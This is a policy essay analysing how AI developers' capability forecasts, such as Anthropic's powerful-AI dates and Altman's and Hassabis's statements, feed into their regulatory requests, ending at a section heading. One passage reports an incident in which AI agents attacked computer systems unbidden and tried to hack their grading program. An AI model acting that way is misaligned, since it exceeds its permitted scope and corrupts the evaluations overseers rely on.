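# Capability Forecasts by AI Developers and Their Influence on Regulation

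## What a capability forecast is and how it becomes a case for a rule

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March that what it calls powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the same letter, it asked for federal testing of AI models, tighter export controls on chips and fifty gigawatts of new electricity supply for the industry.

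The date in that letter is a capability forecast, which is a statement that AI will, may or will not be able to do a given thing by a given time. The forecasts that governments hear most often come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer that sends a forecast to a government is also giving advice, because a legislature that expects machines to do most office work in two years needs different laws, and needs them sooner, than one that expects this in thirty. The developer stands to gain or lose money from what the legislature decides.

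Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though companies define it differently. Powerful AI is Anthropic's term for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works on its own for long periods. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI speeds up the development of the next, better AI.

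### The five parts of a testable forecast

An outsider can check a forecast only if the forecaster supplies a capability, a date, a probability, a basis and a resolution criterion. The basis is the evidence and the reasoning that leads from it to the date. The resolution criterion is the observable fact, fixed in advance, that determines whether the forecast came true.

The capability in a forecast is hard to define. OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which leaves open which work counts and how much is most. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, says Microsoft has set one of its thresholds at $100 billion in profit, which depends on sales as well as on what the machines can do. Such choices move forecast dates by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Artificial General Intelligence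 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that they drafted largely with language models and then checked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues argue that part of the trouble with capability forecasts is that people confuse three events. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then comes into wide use, and later changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

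Four actual statements can be measured against this standard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the race between companies and countries, quotes two of them, from chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The third comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The fourth comes from *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who no longer works for a developer. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit.

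| Speaker | Capability | Date | Probability | Basis | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | None | "Confident" that OpenAI knows how to build it | None in the quotation | None |
| Hassabis, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* | Human-level AI | Three to five years | "Probably" | None in the quotation | None |
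| Amodei | Powerful AI | After "a year or two" more of scaling | "Likely" | Scaling laws, which link computing power to capability | None |
| Kokotajlo | AI that automates AI research and development | End of 2028 | About 50% | AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies | None in his spoken remarks |

Nobody in the table gives a resolution criterion, and only Kokotajlo gives a number. Altman sets no date by which his forecast could be judged wrong. Amodei says powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold. If powerful AI does not appear, the laws may have failed or the inference from them may have been wrong, and a reader could not tell which from his sentence alone. The condition is still useful, because an outsider can watch whether the scaling laws hold in the meantime. Hassabis's "probably" could mean 55% or 90%, and that difference can be enough to change what a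 government ought to do, as the arithmetic below will show.

Even a definite threshold does little to show whether a forecast came true if the company that set it may declare it met in advance. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the company told investors it had met this threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated a day earlier, the company said its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. But an outsider waiting for an observable event to confirm the forecast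 is waiting for something the company already counts as having happened.

A good criterion also has drawbacks. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus must define AGI by concrete tests, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and so probably makes the platforms' dates too early for anyone with a broader idea of AGI. They also warn against treating criteria as automatic triggers for policy. A criterion can settle whether a forecast was right, but not what a government should do. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that their designers meant to last for years, and none of these milestones changed policy much on its own.

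### Near, unstoppable or far off

Developers' forecasts come in three kinds. The most familiar is that powerful AI is near, which often serves as an argument for regulation. In *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, US Senator Schiff (2026) tells the public that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that AI could destroy humanity within a decade, so Congress must act urgently. But the same forecast can also support light regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies present AGI as imminent to justify swift investment and light regulation, and also as distant but inevitable, which sustains the story when a predicted date passes. The paper describes a pattern of talk and does not show what any one speaker intended. It does show that a forecast of nearness supports a particular policy only with a further premise about whether nearness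 requires safeguards or speed.

Another forecast is that nobody can stop AI. If rivals will build it anyway, the argument goes, a strict rule at home changes only who gets there first. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in a 1993 paper for NASA that the advantage from superhuman machines would be so great that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who call a technological transformation inevitable from those who call it likely, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose forecast depends on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. A lawmaker should want to know which of the two a developer means, because a law might still prevent an outcome that is only likely.

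Whether this forecast comes true depends partly on whether governments believe it. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to move first, and a government convinced that restraint is futile will not try it. Sarma and colleagues offer a milder precedent in Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. It became a shared target for the chip industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Developers do not all agree with the forecast. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

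The third kind of forecast is that powerful AI is far off, or that progress will level off before it arrives. In the strongest version, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, today's methods will hit fundamental limits, human-level AI will not arrive until the 2050s or later, and governments should meanwhile regulate particular uses and avoid spending on preparations they will not need. A distant date makes new rules seem less urgent, so a company that opposes them can cite one as readily as a company that wants them can cite a near date, though neither use makes the forecast false.

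### How forecasts reach governments, and why governments listen

The channel a developer uses affects who hears a forecast and who can check it later. Company leaders and former employees testify before legislatures. Companies answer official requests for comment, as Anthropic did in 2025. They also circulate draft bills, as when Amodei published his essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Executives write for the public and brief officials in private. Companies also file documents with securities regulators. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

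These channels do not carry equal weight. A witness who knowingly deceives Congress or a company that misleads investors runs a legal risk that an essayist mostly does not. Outsiders never learn what a company predicted in a private briefing, so they cannot check the prediction afterwards. Public forecasts can also be vague. When Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of the AI platform Hugging Face addressed the Security Council, Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the background as warnings that AI systems "could soon improve themselves" and slip beyond human control. That description gave no date more precise than "soon".

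Governments listen to developers because they have few other sources of information. A new capability exists first inside a company, often for months before release, and only the company can say what its unreleased models do. Sarma and colleagues make this point about recursive self-improvement. The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is internal productivity figures, records of code changes and the workings of the research process, all of which belong to the companies. Outsiders mostly see what the companies' researchers report about themselves, and those researchers have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it on receipt, and a claim about an unreleased model can come close to that. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer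 with access like an employee's, would narrow the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know.

Policymakers defer to developers more than this dependence justifies, though. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a short statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited alarms "loudest from the developers who designed it" as a reason for new global initiatives. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres treated expert opinion as a single assessment when experts were deeply divided. They argue that disagreement about AI's long-run future comes mainly from different beliefs about how technology develops over history, and that computer scientists have no special authority there. This seems right, and it suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a developer's word deserves the most weight on what its current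 models can do, somewhat less on the model now in training, and little extra weight on the 2030s, although policy advice usually relies on all three kinds of claim together.

### The step from a date to a rule

A forecast date becomes a case for a law only when it is compared with lead time, the time a government needs to pass a rule and put it into effect. Amodei argues that scaling laws need to hold for only a year or two longer, while Congress can take several years to act, so lawmakers must begin before the danger is plain to everyone. Participants in policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024 reasoned the same way. Sarma and colleagues report that the participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

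The reasoning fits in one line. Acting now pays when

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance that the capability arrives before a law begun later could take effect, e is the share of the harm that the rule prevents, H is the harm and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose H is 100 in some unit of loss, the rule would prevent half of it (e = 0.5) and the rule costs 10. The left side is then 50p, and the decision turns at p = 0.2. At p = 0.15 the rule saves 7.5 and costs 10, so the government should wait. At p = 0.30 it saves 15, and the government should act. A forecast that moves lawmakers from 0.15 to 0.30 has therefore reversed the decision, though nothing else has changed and the capability remains, on either number, more likely than not to arrive late enough for waiting to do no harm.

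The missing probabilities matter because "could emerge as soon as" is compatible with both 0.15 and 0.30, and a listener who fills in the number in effect chooses the policy. The break-even point also depends heavily on H. If H rises from 100 to 10,000, to represent a catastrophe, the break-even point falls to 0.002, and almost any forecast date is enough to justify the rule. Sarma and colleagues report the objection that arguments of this form can justify nearly any amount of precaution by invoking a large enough disaster. Forecasts of how bad the harm could be therefore deserve as much scrutiny as forecasts of when a capability will emerge.

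The probability p should exclude cases where the capability arrives too soon for even a law begun today to help. Kokotajlo's figure is about 50% by the end of 2028. If we assume for simplicity that the chance stays the same from year to year, the chance of arrival within three years is about 0.60, well above the line. But if a law takes two years, 0.46 of that falls before even a law started now would be in force. If the alternative is starting a year from now, starting now makes a difference only in the third year, when the chance of arrival is 0.14, which is below the line. If the alternative is starting two years from now, the chance of arrival in the period when starting now makes a difference is 0.25, which is enough to justify acting.

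These figures are based on the assumption that all the harm comes when the capability arrives. If the harm spreads over years, a late law still prevents some of it. Even so, a forecast that the capability will arrive very soon is a weaker argument for ordinary legislation than it sounds, and a stronger one for measures that an agency can carry out within months. By Amodei's numbers, a statute that took the usual several years would pass after the capability arrived, which may be why he hopes for policies "being adopted much faster than usual".

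### What the formula leaves out

Early rules are often badly designed, but the formula assumes a well-designed one. Dickinson (2026) defends relying on existing general law in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that regulators who legislate early have to guess at the pace and path of innovation, and that agencies then struggle to update the rules. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to their own benefit and can afford requirements that shut out smaller rivals. His examples, from the printing press to video games, are technologies that frightened people more than they harmed them, so they won't reassure anyone who thinks AI is more like nuclear materials. But his point about guessing does not depend on these examples, and Amodei concedes it from experience. He writes that when safety requirements are a rigid list, those that matter very little can end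 up taking 95% of a company's compliance effort while some of the biggest risks never make the list.

Lawmakers also learn by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, restates a result from investment economics that a firm facing an irreversible choice and an uncertain payoff should demand more than a positive expected return, because the ability to wait has value. Laws are not quite irreversible, but they are hard to repeal. So the right-hand side should be C + B + V, where B is the expected loss from a badly aimed rule and V is the value of what lawmakers would have learned by waiting. If B and V add up to 5, the threshold in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the forecast no longer reverses the decision.

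V can be smaller than it looks. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* says that a chance to wait counts as an option only if there is a real decision to make later. A legislature that will probably still be deadlocked next year gives up little by acting when it can. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that US lawmakers had not reached agreement in September 2026 despite the warnings. V is also smaller if lawmakers learn what they need to know only when the damage occurs. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in tightly connected systems the harms of delay often multiply as failures spread, while the burdens of early safeguards only add up.

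Several writers prefer to begin with rules that produce information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that process regulations can come before the evidence is complete because they help to create it. Amodei says that Anthropic followed this order, backing state laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures before it proposed pre-release approval, under which a model may not be released until a public authority or licensed tester clears it. There is also theoretical support for adjusting rules over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a result by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit on a technology gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about its dangers. Such a limit is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.

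A less expensive rule can also be justified at a lower probability. Suppose a disclosure law prevents only a tenth of the harm but costs 1 instead of 10. With H at 100, its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever p exceeds 0.1. It is therefore worth adopting at p = 0.15, where the more expensive rule was not, even without counting anything lawmakers learn from the disclosures.

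## Forecasts that powerful AI is near

Few developers attach a probability to a forecast, so lawmakers usually have to judge a developer's confidence from words like "could", "expect" and "will". The exact wording therefore matters, as do changes to it between a company's filing, its web summary, a hearing and the next day's news. Anthropic is the easiest developer to follow because its executives have made dated forecasts in sworn testimony, an official filing and a series of essays over more than three years. This record also makes its mistakes the easiest to find, and a rival with fewer forecasts on record has not necessarily been more careful.

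### Biological weapons in two to three years

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security over the next two to three years. He wanted the senators to concentrate on biological risks rather than on existing risks, such as bias, or distant ones, such as losing control of autonomous systems.

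Anthropic spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether its models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that the systems he expected in two to three years would carry a "substantial risk" of supplying all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

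Amodei was forecasting what a model would be able to do, rather than predicting an attack. He gave no figure for "substantial", and his forecast applied only if guardrails were missing. Anthropic was already adding guardrails to its own models.

Amodei based his forecast on the claim that an AI system's power depends roughly on the number of chips that train it, multiplied by their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6-fold to 20-fold a year. Two years at the slow rate gives about 32 times the 2023 level, and three years at the fast rate gives 8,000 times. The range is enormous, but the larger problem is that Amodei never said how much growth a model would need before it could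 fill in the missing steps. He offered senators the details of the biology study in a private briefing. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the steps a chatbot gets right, but without those details the public could not check his conclusion.

He also asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models, and to require new models to pass safety tests before release. He wanted Congress to fund research on testing too, and thought testing was far less developed for AI than for cars or aircraft. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

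The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how quickly the qualifications were dropped. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written statements, said in his opening remarks that a number of the witnesses put the timeline for the most severe biological dangers at two years, and that it might be shorter. A conditional risk in two to three years had become a danger in two years or less, without anyone needing to mislead. In his short spoken statement afterward, Amodei kept "substantial risk" but dropped the clause about guardrails.

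Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who testified beside Amodei, gave a wider range. He thought human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades" and said he was worried about the short end, perhaps five years. It is harder to write a law around such a wide range, but the range made Bengio's uncertainty clear to the senators, which Amodei's forecast of two to three years did not do for his own.

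### Seven wordings of one date

In *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), its March letter to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "based on current research trajectories", powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It was much firmer on the letter's first page, where it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The two statements are consistent, and together they give something close to a proper range, with late 2026 as the early edge and January 2029 as the late edge.

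Anthropic made a stronger forecast in its web summary of the same letter. The letter said that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, but the summary said that the company expected it "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This turned the earliest date into the expected one and narrowed 2027 to its first few months. The summary credits the date to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

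There is no evidence that anyone intended the change, and summaries often omit hedges. But the effect is large, and more people probably read the summary than the filing. A reader of the filing could reasonably put the chance of powerful AI by mid-2027 at 15% or at 50%, while a reader who took the summary literally could hardly go below 50%. In the earlier example, where a rule was worth adopting if the chance was above 20%, the first reader might wait or act, and the second would act.

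Three months later Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. "Buildable" is weaker than "emerge", since something can be buildable before anyone builds it. According to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he kept that wording when he read his statement aloud but changed it when he answered questions. When Representative LaHood asked whether there was a middle ground on a proposed ban on state AI laws, Clark began his answer with a much firmer forecast than the one he had prepared. Minutes later he gave Representative Moulton a much looser one. In September he answered further questions in writing and gave a two-year window (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

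| Date | Where | Wording | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic, letter, first page | "will be built during this Administration" | Arrival by January 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, letter, definition of powerful AI | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | An earliest date |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Arrival within a few months of the new year |
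| June 2025 | Clark, prepared testimony | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Technical feasibility |
| June 2025 | Clark to LaHood, U.S. Congress transcript | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" | One date |
| June 2025 | Clark to Moulton, U.S. Congress transcript | "in single-digit years" | Arrival within nine years |
| September 2025 | Clark, written answers | "2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge" | Arrival by the end of 2027 |

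The forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when. The March letter defines "powerful AI" as able to use a computer as a person does, control laboratory equipment and match Nobel Prize winners, but "truly transformative technology" and "very powerful systems" have no definition. A defender of Clark's forecast could probably find a system at the end of 2026 that fits either of those phrases, while a critic could insist that it match Nobel Prize winners. Clark's prepared testimony did not settle which standard applies, because it described powerful AI only as a major advance beyond current systems and as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

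Anthropic's requests hardly changed over these six months. It wanted the chip controls, model testing and electricity of the March letter, along with faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. The request for export controls depends most on when powerful AI arrives. Clark told the committee that China was multiple years behind in advanced chipmaking. Export controls are most useful before China closes that gap, so they look much more urgent if powerful AI is forecast within those years than if it is forecast for 2040. Clark made this connection explicitly in his September answers, soon after the government decided to license exports of the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that Anthropic had asked it in March to control. He objected that large-scale sales would speed up Chinese AI in exactly the years when he expected very powerful systems.

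The electricity request also depends on the forecast date. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it wanted the fifty gigawatts of new supply by that year. The case for chip controls depends heavily on the date, but the case for faster adoption by agencies hardly depends on it, because the argument is mainly that AI is useful now. Anthropic, which already supplied models to all 18 US intelligence agencies, also stood to gain directly from faster adoption.

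### A ten-year ban on state laws

On June 5, 2025, Amodei published a guest essay in the *New York Times* opposing a provision in President Trump's policy bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Writing for the general public and the senators then weighing the bill, he forecast that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", and said that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He hedged the two-year forecast with "could" and hardly specified what the systems would be able to do.

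CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Anthropic's CEO wanted Congress to write national transparency rules instead of the freeze. The rules would have put into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did voluntarily, according to a description discussed by readers in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025).

Amodei's argument against a ten-year ban on state AI laws doesn't depend on his two-year forecast, although the forecast got the attention. If a sceptic thinks the chance of AI changing the world fundamentally is only 5% in any given year, the chance over ten years is still about 40%. Even the sceptic should hesitate to forbid fifty states from responding for a decade, unless Congress is sure to act in their place. This is the soundest use of a near forecast in any of these documents, because the case against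 the ban would still hold if the forecast turned out to be years too early.

Clark made a related argument to LaHood in the same month. If Congress left a regulatory vacuum and an accident happened, he said, the reaction would be extreme overregulation that could damage the industry. He preferred a federal framework built on transparency, but told Moulton that without one, Congress should keep the option of state laws open. The formula from the previous section includes only the harm that a rule prevents, but Clark was arguing that an early, modest rule might also prevent a bad law.

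*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, published in the magazine Reason, argues that Amodei's preferred rules would leave Anthropic with less competition, and that scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm asks for regulation. The complaint has some merit, because a rule that codifies what three large companies already do costs those companies little and a newcomer more. But Amodei's forecast could be right even if his request was self-serving. The state laws he wanted to keep possible would also have bound Anthropic.

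### Airline rules, then a slowdown

By 2026 Amodei's dates had become firmer. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) wrote that Amodei's January essay contained perhaps his most explicit prediction yet, that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Amodei's June essay on policy gives the conditional forecast already described, that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two.

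In 2023, Amodei could base his forecasts only on extrapolation from models that were bad at dangerous things. In June 2026, he could point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown frontier AI was already a real risk to cybersecurity. He wrote that biological risks might follow soon, with risks from autonomous AI perhaps not far behind. A lawmaker who distrusts extrapolation could still accept the cybersecurity claim.

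Amodei also changed his request, asking for a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or deter a release if the results showed unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds, and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei did not ask for stricter rules. He thought AI might come to look more like nuclear material than an aeroplane, "perhaps relatively soon", but that governments should regulate the dangers that were already emerging.

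In the same essay he used this forecast to ask for faster approval of medicines. If AI produces many more drug candidates, and better ones, the Food and Drug Administration's usual seven to eight years of trials and review will become a bottleneck. He wanted the agency to start deciding now when it would accept AI simulation in place of some animal tests. His support for new checks on AI models but easier approval of drugs depends heavily on premises other than the forecast, such as his view that AI is more dangerous than drugs.

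Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the shape of the risks was unclear, so Anthropic concluded that transparency should come first. His account leaves out that in July 2023 he asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release. By March 2025 the company's position was that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks appeared, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. So the request went from compulsory tests to transparency and back to compulsory tests, while the forecast dates drew nearer. The July 2023 forecast put the danger two to three years off. In March 2025 the forecast was that powerful AI could be less than two years off, and in June 2026 that it was likely after a year or two more of scaling, with the cybersecurity risk already present. Amodei's reason for the middle period is reasonable,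 and he cites his own mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. The approaching danger can help explain the return to compulsory tests, since he argued in June 2026 that the risks had clearly arrived, but it cannot explain the earlier retreat, because Anthropic asked for less in 2025 than in 2023 although the danger it forecast was closer.

Amodei (2026) made the shortest-term forecast in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable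 swarm, misaligned to a similar degree, could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That sentence is heavily hedged. Amodei's worry is about what a swarm "could be capable of", and it assumes that the misalignment persists while the capability grows. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, a breaking-news item for Axios, told readers that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Six months is the near end of Amodei's range, but the item omits the far end and the distinction between a swarm being able to do something and actually doing it. The far end of his 2023 range was also left out in the Senate.

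The forecast's range ends between March and September 2027, but the forecast will be hard to score even then. If no botnet appears, Amodei could fairly say that he had only described a capability, or that the slowdown he asked for had worked. An outsider would have to test directly whether a swarm of current models had that capability.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. The order suits the forecast, because Congress would struggle to pass a statute in six to twelve months and the first step doesn't need one. The second step needs some government help, because competitors who agree to slow down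 together may break antitrust law. A follow-up essay in November went into more detail on legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its principles as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Amodei also explained why he wanted a slowdown now, though in 2023 he had thought the idea made little sense. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is an argument about e in the earlier formula, the share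 of the harm that a rule prevents. It matters at least as much to the case for pacing as the 6 to 12 months do, because a reader who accepts the date but doubts that researchers would use the time well has no strong reason to support the plan.

A year earlier, in 2025, Clark had been more optimistic about how safety would affect speed. When a congressman suggested that the two were conflicting values, Clark answered that he saw no trade-off so far, because seat belts and airbags had helped the car market grow. The committee's main concern was beating China, which may have influenced his answer. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that rigorous standards might mean a substantial slowdown, and in 2026 he was asking for one.

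### Words chosen to provoke

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Google's developer conference in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He said this was partly why he had used some of the terms he did, which he called "a little bit provocative".

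Hassabis was talking about his choice of terms, not confessing to a distorted forecast. He gave his date separately and in plain language. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility. He said he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, with agents as the visible evidence. This was close to his earlier forecast of three to five years. If he had been bending the date to frighten governments, it would probably have moved more.

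Hassabis's striking phrase is weak evidence of when he expects AGI. He would have a motive to use it if he privately expected AGI in 2045 but wanted governments to hurry anyway, and also if he expected it in 2030 and thought his economist friends were complacent. He explained the tactic to a reporter, which counts slightly in favour of sincerity, since people who are manipulating an audience do not usually announce it.

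His remark justifies ignoring the phrase "foothills of the singularity", which specifies no capability or date and which he said he chose partly for its effect on the listener. The remark also shows that he was thinking about timing. A possible executive order would have mandated testing before release, and he said that safety work needed to accelerate and that this was a good moment "to kind of strike while the iron is hot". An official should treat the 2030 date as his forecast and the phrase as advocacy, and ask him how likely he thinks the forecast is, since he gave no probability.

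Kahn reached a similar view of Amodei. He called the January essay a novella-length marketing message as much as a prophecy, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell to large companies, but said this did not make Amodei insincere. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem and says people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real. A forecast can be both sincere and good for business, so its commercial benefit does not show whether the speaker believes it.

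### Altman's three requests

Forecasts that powerful AI is near do not lead naturally to one kind of rule. Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked for different things than other chief executives who make such forecasts, and his own requests have changed.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create a new agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also called for independent audits and safety standards, including tests that a model would have to pass before release. He argued that if the technology went wrong, it could go very wrong. In July, the month Amodei testified before the same subcommittee, Blumenthal took up the idea and put a licensing regime for high-risk AI development first on his list of potential rules.

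Two years later, in May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies could release AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He asked for a light federal framework and argued that companies could not realistically comply with fifty sets of state rules. His reason now was that the United States had to move quickly because China was close behind.

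Altman's two positions can be only partly reconciled. The agency he proposed in 2023 would have licensed developers, which differs from approving each product, just as an airline needs a licence but does not ask permission for each flight. But the tests he proposed that a model had to pass before release amount to pre-release approval. Altman therefore changed at least his request, and perhaps his mind.

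The third version came in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, cited people familiar with Altman's message who said he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. He wanted them to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing before full release, and Altman's proposal would have kept that testing voluntary.

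Amodei published his airline proposal in the same month. The two men ran the two best-known American AI companies, and both thought that very capable AI was close, but Amodei asked Congress for a power to block releases and Altman asked it not to create one. In the formula, a near date raises p, the chance of early arrival, and they were not far apart on p. They differed over C, the cost of an approval gate, which Altman evidently thought was very high because delay would help China. They may also have differed over e, which a forecast date cannot settle. Testing without a veto prevents most of the harm if government scientists can find the dangers and companies will fix what they find, but much less if companies will sometimes release anyway.

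Altman's requests for regulation did not follow his own forecasts either. He was more confident about AGI in 2025 than in 2023, but he asked for weaker rules. By 2025 he also faced a different administration and more competitors, and the public record doesn't show how much either affected his requests. Amodei similarly backed away from compulsory tests between 2023 and 2025 but then supported them again, so the change in political climate cannot fully explain both men's positions.

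In September 2026 Altman changed his position again. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that he supported Amodei's call for pacing and welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", and that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. This time he gave a technical reason, that the industry's older safety policies concentrated on the release of finished models and missed what happens during development. OpenAI would therefore write a safety case, a documented argument that a step is safe, before any training run that it expected to "significantly increase capability". If he is right, requiring government approval at release would come too late for some of the dangers. This is a better argument against relying on release approval than the one about China, but it also supports giving the government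 some say over training.

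## Forecasts that AI cannot be stopped

In 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous because China was close behind. He was relying on a forecast of what would happen if America slowed down. The argument is that someone will build powerful AI, because several companies in at least two countries are able to and the rewards are very large. If the United States holds back, a rival, usually said to be China, will build it first. On this view, the world would be worse off if China were first, so policy should help American companies win.

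The conclusion is compatible with different policies, because a government can help its companies win either by speeding them up or by slowing the rival down. OpenAI has mostly asked for the first and Anthropic for the second.

### What the companies asked for

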